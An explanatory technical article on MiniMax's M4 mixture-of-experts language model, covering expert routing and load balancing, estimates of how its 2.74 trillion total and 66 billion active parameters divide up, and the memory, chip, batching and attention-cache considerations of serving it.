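# MiniMax M4: a 2.74-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 66 billion active parameters

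## What a mixture-of-experts model is, and what MiniMax released

MiniMax, an AI company based in Shanghai, released the large language model MiniMax M4 on 3 December 2026. MiniMax says M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters (the numbers that training sets) and uses 66 billion of them to process each token, or small piece of text. M4 can work with up to a million tokens at once. It accepts text, images and video, according to *MiniMax M4 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language summary of the company's technical report. For now, customers can use M4 only through MiniMax's own services, chiefly its API (a paid connection for other software) and its coding tool, MiniMax Code. MiniMax has not yet published the weights, the parameter files that would let others run M4 on their own machines. It plans to do so after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according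 to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

MiniMax ranks M4 against open-weight models, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis still listed it as closed-weight on 5 December, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). Outsiders have tested the quality of M4's answers through the API, but Park points out that nobody outside the company can reproduce the figures for its internal structure until the weights are released. The sizes given here are therefore MiniMax's own claims.

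The gap between 2.74 trillion and 66 billion comes from the type of model M4 is, a mixture of experts (MoE).

### Tokens, layers and the feed-forward block

A token is often a word or part of a word. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (68 in M4). It uses the output of the last layer to predict the next token. Images and video also enter the stack as vectors of the same kind.

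M4 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. The first is attention, which mixes information between tokens. If a sentence contains "it", attention can bring in information from the earlier noun that "it" refers to. The second is the feed-forward block, which works on one token's vector at a time. It multiplies the vector by a large grid of parameters, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another large grid. Each part adds its output to the vector it received.

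In an ordinary "dense" model, every token goes through the same feed-forward block in each layer, so every token uses all the parameters. A bigger block can store more of what the model learns, but it also increases the computation needed for each token.

An MoE layer keeps the attention part and replaces the single feed-forward block with many parallel blocks, called experts. A small learned function, the router, sends each token to only a few of them. The designer can keep adding experts with little change in the compute per token, as long as each token uses the same number of experts. Not every layer needs experts. GShard, an early Google system, replaced every other feed-forward block, as *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) describes.

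The name "expert" is somewhat misleading. Any division of labour among the experts is learned in training rather than assigned, and it need not match subjects a person would recognise, such as chemistry or French.

### How the router picks experts

Most MoE models have routed experts, which process only the tokens sent to them. Many also have one or more shared experts, which process every token. For a single token in a single layer, the steps are:

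1. The router compares the token's vector with a set of learned numbers for each routed expert, and produces one score per expert.
2. It keeps the *k* highest scores and drops the rest. This is called top-*k* routing.
3. It converts the surviving scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1, using a standard function called softmax.
4. The chosen experts run. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight, sums the results, and adds the output of the shared expert and the vector that came in.

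Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives a formula for this which, with one shared expert included, comes to:

$$y = x + \sum_{i \in K} g_i\,E_i(x) + E_{\text{shared}}(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in K} e^{s_j}}$$

Here *x* is the token's vector, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the router's score for expert *i*, *K* is the set of chosen experts, *g<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of expert *i*, and *E<sub>i</sub>(x)* is that expert's output.

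Take a made-up layer with eight routed experts and top-2 routing. For one token, the router produces these scores:

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 1.9 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Experts 2 and 5 have the highest scores, 1.9 and 1.1, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.69 and 0.31. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose vectors have only two numbers (in M4 they have 7,168). If expert 2 outputs (1, −2) and expert 5 outputs (3, 1), the weighted sum is 0.69 × (1, −2) + 0.31 × (3, 1) = (1.62, −1.07). If the shared expert outputs (0.5, 0.5) and the incoming vector was (1, 2), the layer adds both to the weighted sum and passes on (3.12, 1.43). The other six experts are not used for this token. The next token gets its own scores and may go to two other experts, and the next MoE layer has its own router and experts.

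In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer and colleagues trained the router together with the rest of the model by ordinary back-propagation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error. The weights *g* make this possible. If giving expert 2 a little more weight would have improved the prediction, training slightly raises its score for similar tokens. A tiny change in a score can also swap one expert for another in the top *k*, which creates what the paper calls "theoretically scary discontinuities". The paper reports that these had not caused problems in practice.

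This way of training works only if *k* is at least 2. With a single chosen expert, softmax over its one score is always 1, so the weight gives the router no training signal. *Dynamic Multi-Branch Layers for On-Device Neural Machine Translation* (2021) makes this point about the 2017 design. Later top-1 models had to calculate the weight differently.

### Why routers collapse onto a few experts

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts. At the start of training, all the experts are about equally bad, but chance puts one or two slightly ahead. The router picks those, and the training they get improves them and raises their scores, so they receive even more tokens. Li notes that an expert learns nothing from a token when the router skips it, and a rarely chosen expert may go untrained for a long time. In the worst case, the model stores many parameters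 that contribute almost nothing.

Uneven use of experts also slows the model down. Large models spread their experts over many chips, and a layer can't finish until its busiest chip does. If one chip holds a heavily used expert, the others sit idle while it finishes.

In the made-up layer, a thousand tokens with top-2 routing make 2,000 assignments, or 250 for each of the eight experts if the load is even. If routing collapses completely, two experts get 1,000 each and the other six get none. Li measures the unevenness as the standard deviation of the loads divided by their mean, which is 0 in the even case and about 1.73 in the collapsed one.

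The older of the two main remedies is an auxiliary balance loss. Training lowers a number, the loss, that measures how badly the model predicts. Designers add a second term to the loss that grows when the experts' loads are uneven. *Dive into Big Model Training* gives one version, which squares the fraction of the input that each expert receives and averages the squares. With an even load, each of the eight experts has 1/8 of the assignments, and the average is 1/64. In the collapsed case, two experts have half each, and the average is 1/16, four times as high. Lowering the total loss therefore also pushes the router to spread tokens out.

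Training now has two aims, which can conflict. If the balance term is too weak, the collapse still happens. If it is too strong, the router sends tokens to underused experts even when a busier one would have handled them better. Li seems right to warn that an even load, though good for throughput, doesn't show that the experts have learned usefully different things.

The other remedy gives each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to that expert's score before picking the top *k*. After each training batch, the training software lowers the bias of experts that received too many tokens and raises the bias of those that received too few. In the usual version, the bias affects only which experts the router picks, and the weights still come from the original scores.

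Suppose expert 2 in the example has been overloaded and now has a bias of −1.0, while the underused expert 4 has a bias of +0.3. For the same token, expert 2's selection score falls from 1.9 to 0.9, expert 4's rises from 0.7 to 1.0, and expert 5's stays at 1.1. The router therefore picks experts 5 and 4, with weights of 0.60 and 0.40 based on their original scores of 1.1 and 0.7. This shifts the load without adding a term to the loss, so balancing no longer competes with prediction in the training signal. However, the token no longer goes to the expert that originally scored highest for it.

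Some systems also cap the number of tokens an expert can accept. *Dive into Big Model Training* describes a design in which the layer does not process tokens over the cap.

Some routing methods force an even load from the start. Li describes two of them. BASE Layers treats routing as an assignment problem in which every expert must get an equal share of tokens. In Expert Choice, each expert picks a fixed number of tokens, instead of each token picking its experts. Both methods guarantee balance, but they need to see a whole batch of tokens before deciding where any of them goes, which suits training better than it suits a chatbot producing one token after another. Top-*k* routing with a small correction for balance has remained the standard for language models.

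### Total parameters, active parameters and sparsity

Four measures describe how big an MoE model is and how much of it a token uses.

| Measure | Definition | MiniMax M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | All the numbers the model stores | 2.74 trillion |
| Active parameters | The parameters used to process one token | 66 billion |
| Active share | Active parameters divided by total parameters | 2.4% |
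| Expert sparsity | Routed experts per layer divided by *k* | 384 / 4 = 96 |

The first two values are MiniMax's, the expert counts come from Park and apply to text tokens, and the other figures are simple division.

Active share and expert sparsity are easy to mix up. An expert sparsity of 96 means that a token uses about 1% of the routed experts, yet M4's active share is 2.4%. The difference comes from the always-active parameters, which every token uses: attention, shared experts, any ordinary dense layers and the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors). Up to small differences in how people count, as Li cautions, the relation is:

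$$\text{active} \approx \text{always-active} + \frac{k}{N} \times \text{routed}$$

where *N* is the number of routed experts per layer and "routed" is the number of parameters in all of them together. A small model with 1 billion always-active parameters and 8 billion in its routed experts, using two experts out of eight, has 1 + (2/8) × 8 = 3 billion active parameters out of 9 billion. Its expert sparsity is 4, and its active share is 33% rather than 25%.

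Small test models in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) show that the share of experts a token uses can differ widely from the share of parameters it uses. Every model has 81.8 million active parameters, which is also the dense model's total. With four experts in use, the total is 157.7 million for a model with 32 experts and 764.6 million for one with 256. The 256-expert model has an expert sparsity of 64, so a token uses under 2% of its experts, but its active share is still almost 11% because the always-active parts make up a significant share of such a small model. The number of experts also means little by itself, since a model with 64 experts and two in use has the same total as one with 128 experts of half the size and four in use.

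The computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters. Each active parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, and parameters in idle experts are not used. M4 therefore needs around 130 billion operations per token, while a dense model with 2.74 trillion parameters would need about forty times as many. These rough estimates exclude the computation for comparing each token with earlier ones in attention, which depends on the length of the text.

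The memory a mixture-of-experts model needs depends on its total parameter count. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be available, and a server handling many users' requests at once will be using most of them at any moment. A model with a low active share therefore needs little computation for its size, but takes as much memory as a dense model with the same total.

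*DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese MoE model with 748.5 billion text parameters, on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. The model has 40 layers with 384 routed experts each, 15,360 in all, and each token uses six per layer, or 240. The other 15,000 or so add no computation for that token, but they still have to be stored. Attention, the shared experts and the other parts that every token needs take up only about 7.6 GiB, so they stay in memory. The whole model takes up 337.6 GiB even after heavy compression, around fourteen times the laptop's memory, so the software fetches experts from storage as tokens need them and caches some for reuse. A server instead sends each token to the chips that already hold its experts.

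### Where the idea came from

*Statistical Perspective of Top-K Sparse Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* (2023) traces the idea to work by Jacobs and colleagues in 1991, in which a gating network blended the outputs of several experts. All of those experts usually ran on every input, so adding experts required more computation. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues ran only the top *k* experts for each input. GShard then built top-2 MoE layers into a transformer with more than 600 billion parameters, and Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified the routing to one expert per token and trained models of up to a trillion parameters. The shared expert came from DeepSpeed-MoE in 2022, according to *Shortcut-connected Expert Parallelism for Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). In 2024 DeepSeekMoE, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, combined a shared expert with splitting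 large experts into many small ones and using more of them per token. Choosing two experts out of eight allows 28 combinations, while cutting each expert in half and choosing four out of sixteen allows 1,820 for the same computation. M4 belongs to this line of designs, with 384 routed experts and one shared expert in each MoE layer.

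## How M4's 384 experts per layer yield 66 billion active parameters

The first four of M4's 68 layers are dense and the other 64 are MoE layers, according to Park's *MiniMax M4 출시*, which takes the layout from MiniMax's technical report, *Scaling Model Intelligence Under Compute Constraints*. Each MoE layer has 384 routed experts and one shared expert, and a text token uses four of the routed ones. The model's hidden width, which is the length of a token's vector, is 7,168.

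The whole model therefore has 64 × 384 = 24,576 routed experts, and a text token uses 256 of them. These counts, with the total and active parameter counts, are enough to calculate the size of one expert and then where the 66 billion active parameters are. The sizes below are calculations from MiniMax's layout and parameter totals.

Keeping the first few layers dense is common in MoE models. DeepSeekMoE kept its first layer dense because expert loads there were especially slow to even out during training. MiniMax may have kept M4's first four layers dense for the same reason. As a result, M4 has about 170 billion fewer parameters than it would if all 68 layers had routed experts.

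### The size of one expert

The always-active parameters count towards both the total and the active figure, so subtracting one from the other leaves just the routed experts that a token does not use:

$$2.74\ \text{trillion} - 0.066\ \text{trillion} = 2.674\ \text{trillion}$$

In each MoE layer a token uses four routed experts and leaves 380 idle. Over 64 layers that makes 24,320 idle experts, so each one has

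$$\frac{2.674\ \text{trillion}}{64 \times 380} \approx 110\ \text{million parameters.}$$

This assumes that all routed experts are the same size, as they are in nearly every MoE language model. It also ignores a few parts of the model that count toward the total but that a text token barely uses, such as the image encoder and most rows of the embedding table. These probably come to 1 or 2 billion parameters, less than 0.1% of the inactive parameters, so they hardly affect the result.

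Most current language models use a gated version of the feed-forward block, which has three grids of parameters (weight matrices) where the simplest version has two. The first two matrices each turn the token's 7,168 numbers into a new list. The block applies a non-linear function to one list, multiplies the two lists together entry by entry, and uses the third matrix to turn the result back into 7,168 numbers. The length of the lists in the middle is the expert's inner width. If M4's experts have this form, then

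$$3 \times 7{,}168 \times \text{inner width} \approx 110\ \text{million},$$

which gives an inner width of about 5,113.

The true width is almost certainly 5,120. Chips process matrices in fixed-size blocks, so designers choose widths that are multiples of numbers like 64 or 128. MiniMax's parameter counts are rounded. A total between 2.735 and 2.745 trillion and an active count between 65.5 and 66.5 billion would put the width between about 5,103 and 5,123. The only multiple of 32 in that range is 5,120, which is also a multiple of 128. An expert of that width has 110.1 million parameters.

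The size of an expert is more certain than its shape. If each expert had two matrices instead of three, the same 110.1 million parameters would give an inner width of 7,680, an equally round number. Three matrices are much more common, and the rest of the calculation is the same either way.

Each expert's inner width of 5,120 is smaller than the hidden width, whereas a dense model's feed-forward block is usually several times wider than its input vector. M4 compensates by running four routed experts and a shared expert of the same size at once, which gives a combined inner width of 25,600, about 3.6 times the hidden width. The computation in an M4 layer is therefore close to that in an ordinary dense layer, though the layer's 384 routed experts hold 42 billion parameters.

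### Where the 66 billion active parameters are

A text token uses 4 routed experts in each of 64 layers, or 256 in total, which hold 256 × 110.1 million = 28.2 billion parameters. The other 37.8 billion, more than half of the 66 billion, are always active, whichever experts the router chooses.

Attention is the biggest part of the rest of the model, and Park gives most of attention's dimensions, so we can check whether the rest could plausibly be that large. To read from earlier tokens, attention produces queries, vectors that it compares with a stored vector for each earlier token. Each layer of M4 does this in 128 parallel "heads", each with a query of 256 numbers. In MSA2, MiniMax's attention design, all the heads share one stored vector per token. Each head returns 192 numbers, and the layer combines the 128 results into a single vector of the usual width.

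If the matrices have the simplest possible shapes, each layer needs:

- 7,168 × (128 × 256) = 235 million parameters to produce the queries
- (128 × 192) × 7,168 = 176 million to combine the results
- about 2 million to produce the shared stored vector
- about 16 million for the indexer, a small component that selects which earlier tokens the heads will read.

This comes to 428 million per layer, or 29.1 billion over 68 layers. The other parts need more guesswork:

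| Always-active part | Assumption | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, 68 layers | Simplest matrix shapes | 29.1 |
| Shared experts, 64 | Same size as a routed expert | 7.0 |
| Dense feed-forward blocks, 4 | Each as wide as five experts together | 2.2 |
| Output table | Vocabulary of 200,000 tokens | 1.4 |
| Routers, 64 | One score per routed expert | 0.2 |
| Sum | | 40.0 |

The output table turns the last layer's vector into a score for every possible next token, so the model uses the whole table for each prediction. The list leaves out the input embedding table because each token needs only one row of it.

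The sum is 2.2 billion (about 6%) higher than the 37.8 billion derived from MiniMax's totals, a fairly good match given how many inputs are assumptions. Halving the width of the dense blocks would remove 1.1 billion. Leaving the output table out of the active count, as some developers do, would remove another 1.4 billion. With both changes, the sum would be 37.5 billion, which agrees with the derived figure to within the rounding of MiniMax's totals.

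The attention estimate matters most, because some models compress the token's vector into a shorter one before producing the queries from it. If M4 did this with an intermediate vector of 2,048 numbers, its query matrices would shrink from 235 million to 82 million parameters per layer. The sum in the table would then fall to 29.6 billion, about 8 billion too low, so the simple, uncompressed shapes fit better. Compression is still possible, since a shared expert twice as wide as assumed would fill most of the gap, but reaching 66 billion that way would take a less ordinary design.

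If the simple shapes are right, attention has slightly more active parameters (29.1 billion) than the routed experts (28.2 billion). Sharing one stored vector among 128 heads reduces the memory M4 needs for earlier tokens, but each head still needs its own part of the query and output matrices, which contain nearly all of attention's parameters.

### Why the total is 42 times the active count and not 96 times

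The sizes derived above show how far the always-active parameters pull M4's ratio of total to active parameters below its expert sparsity of 96:

| | Whole model (billions) | Used per text token (billions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,706 | 28.2 | 96 |
| Always-active parameters | 37.8 | 37.8 | 1 |
| Sum | 2,744 | 66.0 | 41.6 |

The 37.8 billion always-active parameters add only 1.4% to the routed total, but they more than double the number used per token. (The sum of 2,744 billion rounds to MiniMax's 2.74 trillion, which is a small check on the expert size.)

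This also limits how much MiniMax could reduce the active count by using fewer experts per token. Switching M4 from top-4 to top-2 routing, with everything else unchanged, would double expert sparsity to 192 but cut active parameters only from 66 billion to about 52 billion, or roughly a fifth. Even a version with no routed experts would use 37.8 billion parameters per token. Keeping top-4 routing but doubling the number of experts to 768 per layer, each at its current size, would also give an expert sparsity of 192. The total would rise to about 5.4 trillion parameters, while the active count would stay near 66 billion. At M4's proportions, greater sparsity is mainly a way to store more parameters and does much less to reduce the computation per token.

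### Images, video and the rest of the routing

A separate vision encoder turns images and video into the vectors that enter M4's layers. TrustList's *MiniMax M4 launch* (2026), an entry in a software directory, puts the encoder at 631 million parameters. If that is right, the encoder makes up about 0.02% of the model, and it does not run for text tokens.

Image and video tokens may not use the same number of experts as text. Park gives the figure of four specifically for text tokens and, in describing the layout, gives no number for other kinds. MiniMax's launch post gives 66 billion active parameters per token without distinguishing between kinds of input. Adding or removing one routed expert in every MoE layer changes the active count by 7 billion, so an image token with two experts per layer would use about 52 billion parameters and one with eight would use about 94 billion. For now, it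 is safest to read the 66 billion as a figure for text.

Park's description of the MoE layers gives the expert counts but not the other details of the routing, which the technical report may specify. Four of them would help outsiders to understand M4:

**Scoring.** The router may convert scores into weights with softmax, as in the standard formula, or with a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a number between 0 and 1. In the earlier eight-expert example, softmax turned the winning scores of 1.9 and 1.1 into weights of 0.69 and 0.31. Sigmoid values scaled to add up to 1 would give weights of 0.54 and 0.46, so the layer would use the same two experts but blend their outputs more evenly.

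With 384 experts per layer and top-4 routing, each expert would process one token in 96 if the load were even. MiniMax could use a balance loss, an adjustable bias or both to keep the load close to even. The choice barely affects the parameter count, because a bias adds only one number per expert.

**Expert grouping.** Some models divide the experts into groups, often one group per machine, and restrict how many groups a token can use. This reduces traffic between machines but leaves the router fewer combinations of experts to choose from. Without groups, M4's router can pick any of about 892 million sets of four experts. If it had to take one expert from each of four groups of 96, it could pick from only about 85 million.

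Some models have an extra multi-token prediction module, which predicts further tokens ahead and can speed up training and text generation. If M4 had such a module with its own 384 experts, and MiniMax counted it in the 2.74 trillion, the idle parameters would be spread over 65 sets of experts. Each expert would then have about 108 million parameters and an inner width near 5,030. That would be an odd width to choose, so the total probably covers just the 64 MoE layers, whether or not M4 has an extra module.

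### Few wide experts or many narrow ones

For the same total and active parameter counts, designers can choose how finely to divide the experts, a property called granularity. M4 uses fairly few, wide experts for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 also has 384 routed experts per layer, but they are narrower and each token uses eight.

Comparisons of this kind often start with the number of possible combinations. Choosing four experts out of 384 allows about 892 million combinations per layer, and choosing eight allows about 1.1 × 10<sup>16</sup>, some 12 million times as many. However, moving M4 from top-4 to top-8 with its present experts would also raise the active count to 94 billion, so the larger number isn't free. A fairer comparison splits the experts as DeepSeekMoE did, halving each one and using twice as many:

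| | M4 | M4 with every expert halved |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts per MoE layer | 384 | 768 |
| Inner width (estimated) | 5,120 | 2,560 |
| Routed experts per token | 4 | 8 |
| Expert sparsity | 96 | 96 |
| Active parameters in routed experts | 28.2 billion | 28.2 billion |
| Possible combinations per layer | 8.9 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

The halved version can reproduce anything the original does, because its router could always pick the two halves of an original expert together.

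Narrow experts can let the router choose more precisely. Suppose half of an expert's parameters are useful for chemical formulas and the other half for legal citations. For a token in a chemistry paper, the model has to run both halves, and the computation on the legal half is wasted. If the expert is split in two, the router can select just the chemical half and use the saved computation for another expert that is useful for that token. Real experts rarely divide so neatly, but the same reasoning applies to whatever patterns they learn.

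The number of possible combinations is a poor measure of this benefit. A model with top-8 routing over 768 experts has far more combinations in one layer than there are tokens in any training set, so it will never use most of them. It learns the individual experts, and the layer adds up their outputs, so it doesn't learn each combination separately. M4 also selects experts separately in each of its 64 MoE layers, which gives about 10<sup>573</sup> possible routes through the model even with wide experts, so it isn't short of combinations. If wide experts do make M4 worse, it is because a token has to use parameters it doesn't need along with the ones it does.

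The clearest hardware advantage of wide experts is that they require less communication between chips. With top-4 routing, each layer sends at most four copies of a token's vector to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Over 64 layers, that is up to about 1.8 million numbers sent per token, and a similar amount comes back. Halved experts could double both figures, though the increase would be smaller when chosen experts share a chip, because they can use the same copy. Each copy sent to a wide expert also leads to twice as much useful arithmetic as one sent to a halved expert, so the chips have more work to do while other vectors are in transit.

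Larger matrices also make better use of a chip. A chip can usually calculate much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory, so it runs best when it does many operations for each number it moves. When one of an expert's matrices processes 1,000 tokens during training, the chip does about 1,500 operations for each number it reads or writes at an inner width of 5,120, and about 1,300 at 2,560. This modest difference almost disappears when a chip handles only a few tokens per expert, because reading the weights then takes up nearly all the memory traffic and both designs have the same number of weights to read. The narrower experts still add the overhead of starting and tracking twice as many small calculations.

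Narrow experts have one hardware advantage, because they can spread the load more evenly. Suppose 64 chips each hold six of the routed experts in one M4 layer, and the system processes 960 tokens at once. Each chip then receives 60 expert assignments on average. If routing were random, the typical variation would be about eight assignments, or 13%. With twelve half-sized experts per chip, the average would be 120 assignments and the typical variation about eleven, or 9%. Because a layer has to wait for its busiest chip, the smaller variation saves some time. Real routing isn't random, and a good balancing method matters more than this effect, but the effect offsets part of what wide experts gain.

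Wide experts fit MiniMax's stated priorities. In its launch post, MiniMax lists three design principles, of which the first is to run efficiently across different families of chips and the second is to design the model and its hardware use together. Connections between chips vary a lot from one family to another, and a model that sends fewer vectors depends less on fast connections. MiniMax does not give this as the reason for the experts' width in the post, so the link is an inference from the company's general aims.

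It is harder to measure how much quality a model gives up in exchange, because researchers have to train models that differ only in granularity. MiniMax made such a comparison for its earlier M2 models. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, considers it useful because the company held total parameters, active parameters and training tokens constant. But the M2 models are much smaller. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives about 10 billion active parameters for M2.7, less than a sixth of M4's 66 billion. The best granularity may depend on the model's size and the chips it runs on, so a result for M2 would not show whether four wide experts are the right choice for M4.

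## Running M4: memory, chips, speed and price

The main drawback of M4's sparsity is the memory it requires, because the chips need quick access to all 24,576 routed experts. At one byte per parameter, M4 needs ten or twenty AI chips, depending on the chip, while a dense model with 66 billion parameters would fit on one.

### How many chips it takes to hold M4

Servers usually store each parameter in 8 or 4 bits, so M4's weights take 2.74 TB or 1.37 TB. The weights need to be held in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast and scarce memory attached to an AI chip. MiniMax runs M4 on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and compares the results with those of rival models on Nvidia's GB300.

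| | Ascend 950DT | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM per chip | 144 GB | 278 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1 quadrillion | 5 quadrillion |
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 15 quadrillion |
| Chips needed to hold M4 at 8 bits | 20 | 10 |
| Chips needed to hold M4 at 4 bits | 10 | 5 |

The last two rows are calculations. The Huawei figures come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a Huawei keynote given a year before the chip was due. Epoch AI, a research group, gave the same memory figures in 2026. Nvidia advertises 288 GB of memory for the GB300, of which 278 GB is usable, according to *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

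These chip counts are bare minimums. Twenty 950DTs have 2,880 GB of memory between them, so the 8-bit weights would fill 95% of it and leave little for users' conversations. Common 4-bit formats also store scaling factors that add about 6% to the size of the weights, which would raise the 4-bit minimums to 11 and 6 chips.

MiniMax estimates that HBM costs $220 per gigabyte, according to TechNode's *MiniMax open-sources MFlashKV, shifting AI inference cache from HBM to SSDs* (2026). At that price, the HBM needed to hold one 8-bit copy of M4 would cost about $600,000, compared with about $14,500 for the dense 66-billion-parameter model.

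### Why M4 needs many users at once

A model first processes the whole prompt together, a stage called prefill. It then writes the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Each token normally takes a full pass through the layers, and during each pass the chips have to read the weights they use from HBM. If there is only one token to process, this reading takes far longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore decode for many users together, collecting one token from each into a batch so that they can read each weight once and use it for every token that needs it.

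Batching works less well for a sparse model, because different tokens need different experts. With even routing, each of M4's experts receives one token in 96. In a batch of *B* tokens, that comes to *B*/96 tokens per expert on average, and the expected share of a layer's experts that receive at least one token is

$$1 - \left(\frac{95}{96}\right)^{B}.$$

The last column below uses this formula, the expert size of 110.1 million parameters and the 37.8 billion always-active parameters, all at 8 bits.

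| Tokens in the batch | Average tokens per expert | Share of a layer's experts in use | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 66 GB |
| 8 | 0.08 | 8% | 32 GB |
| 64 | 0.67 | 49% | 21 GB |
| 256 | 2.7 | 93% | 10 GB |
| 1,024 | 10.7 | nearly 100% | 2.7 GB |
| 4,096 | 42.7 | 100% | 0.7 GB |

Increasing the batch from 1 token to 64 cuts M4's memory traffic per token only by a factor of three. In a dense model it would fall by a factor of 64, to about 1 GB per token for a model with 66 billion parameters. In small batches, some of M4's experts serve only one token, and for each of these the chips read 110 million parameters and use them once. Extra tokens add almost no memory traffic only once nearly all the experts are in use, somewhere above 256 tokens.

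A chip's arithmetic units need far larger batches than that to stay busy. A 950DT can do 250 operations at 8-bit precision for every byte it reads. Each parameter is one byte and is used in two operations per token, so an expert would need about 125 tokens per pass before arithmetic rather than memory became the limit. That would take a batch of 12,000 tokens. The GB300 can do more operations per byte, so it would need a batch of about 30,000. Decoding batches rarely come near either size, so memory bandwidth usually matters more than peak arithmetic speed.

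Real routing is uneven, and tokens on similar subjects tend to share experts, so a small batch may use somewhat fewer experts than the formula gives. Measurements still show the overall pattern. SemiAnalysis tested MiniMax's much smaller M2.5 and M2.7 models on the GB300 with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. With about 613 requests running at once, each chip handled 12,484 tokens per second at a cost of $0.051 per million tokens. With about 63 requests, each chip handled 4,972 tokens per second at $0.129 per million, about two and a half times the cost.

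### Spreading the experts over chips

Since M4 has to be spread across many chips, the usual approach is expert parallelism, in which each chip stores a different subset of each MoE layer's experts. On 96 chips, for example, each chip would hold four of the 384 experts in each layer. Each chip also runs attention for its own users and sends their token vectors to the chosen experts.

Spreading the experts across chips also makes the batches larger. If each of the 96 chips serves 16 users, each pass processes 1,536 tokens, and each expert receives 16 of them on average. Each chip then reads only its own four experts per layer and handles an average of 64 token assignments. With a larger group of chips, each chip therefore reads fewer expert weights while each expert processes no fewer tokens, but there is more traffic between chips.

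Operators use this approach even when they don't have to. Software vendor Alauda's deployment guide, *MiniMax-M2.5 (W8A8)*, describes a model with about 230 GB of weights, which would fit in one server with eight 64 GB Huawei cards. Alauda ran it on two such servers instead, putting 16 of each layer's 256 experts on each card.

### MSA2: a smaller record of the conversation

Expert weights share HBM with the KV cache, a record of earlier tokens that attention reads when the model generates the next one. The cache grows with every token in a conversation, and each user needs a separate one. Coding agents need the largest caches because they may work for hours and accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens. In its launch post, MiniMax says HBM capacity was a main limit on how much of its computing power it could use, partly because HBM is scarce in China.

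MiniMax's new attention design, MSA2, reduces both the size of the record and the amount of it that each token reads. Park describes four changes from the company's earlier design, MSA:

- The single vector that the 128 attention heads share in each layer holds 256 numbers per token and acts as both key (what a query is compared with) and value (what attention passes on), which makes the cache a quarter of its former size.
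- An indexer scores the conversation in blocks of 16 tokens and picks 128 blocks. MSA picked 16 blocks of 128 tokens. Both designs read 2,048 tokens, but MSA2 can take them from up to 128 separate places in the text, so it spends less of its budget on irrelevant text around a useful sentence.
- The indexer merges every four neighbouring index keys into one, which cuts its own computation and storage to a quarter. Attention itself still uses the uncompressed vectors.
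- Each layer's blocks are chosen two layers early, so the system has time to fetch them.

At 8 bits, each token's 256 numbers take up 256 bytes per layer, or 17.4 kilobytes across 68 layers. A million-token conversation therefore needs 17.4 GB, plus about 2.2 GB if the index keys also use 8 bits. In MSA's format, both parts would be four times as large, about 78 GB in total.

If MiniMax held M4's 8-bit weights on 24 Ascend 950DTs, the chips would have about 710 GB of HBM left. That could hold nine conversations of a million tokens each in the old format, or 36 in the new one, if the chips needed no memory for anything else. Most conversations are much shorter, but the new format would still fit four times as many. An operator could also use the new format to run the same number of conversations on fewer chips, with more of each chip's memory holding experts.

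### MFlashKV: moving the record to SSDs

For each token, attention reads only 0.2% of a million-token conversation in each layer. The system can't delete the rest, because the next token may need different blocks. MFlashKV, MiniMax's storage software, therefore keeps the whole record on solid-state drives (SSDs), which are much cheaper and slower than HBM. HBM holds only the index, the first and most recent blocks of each conversation, and a cache of often-read blocks.

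When the indexer picks blocks for a layer two steps ahead, MFlashKV checks which of them are missing from HBM. The chip requests those directly from the SSDs while it continues with the layers in between. The block size also helps, because 16 tokens at 256 bytes each fill exactly one 4,096-byte SSD page. Attention starts once every selected block has arrived, so a late block delays the layer.

With a two-layer head start, an SSD fetch has about 0.4 milliseconds to finish. This estimate comes from MiniMax's test, in which TechNode reports that M4 took a median of 14.2 milliseconds per output token, or about 0.2 milliseconds per layer if spread evenly over 68 layers. An SSD typically needs around 0.1 milliseconds to return a small block, so the fetch can fit as long as the drives aren't overloaded. Overload is a real concern because the blocks selected for one output token add up to about 36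 MB over all layers. MiniMax quotes a rate of 1,589 tokens per second for the 950DT. If a chip running at that rate found none of the blocks in HBM, it would have to fetch 57 GB per second, several times what one fast SSD can deliver. The scheme therefore depends on consecutive tokens using mostly the same blocks.

In MiniMax's replay test with 768 simultaneous sessions, the SSD version reached 99.3% of the throughput of a version that kept everything in HBM, with the same median time per token. A median can hide occasional long waits, but this is good evidence that the approach works at that load. MiniMax has released the code under the permissive MIT licence, with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips, so outsiders can check this part of the system before they have M4's weights.

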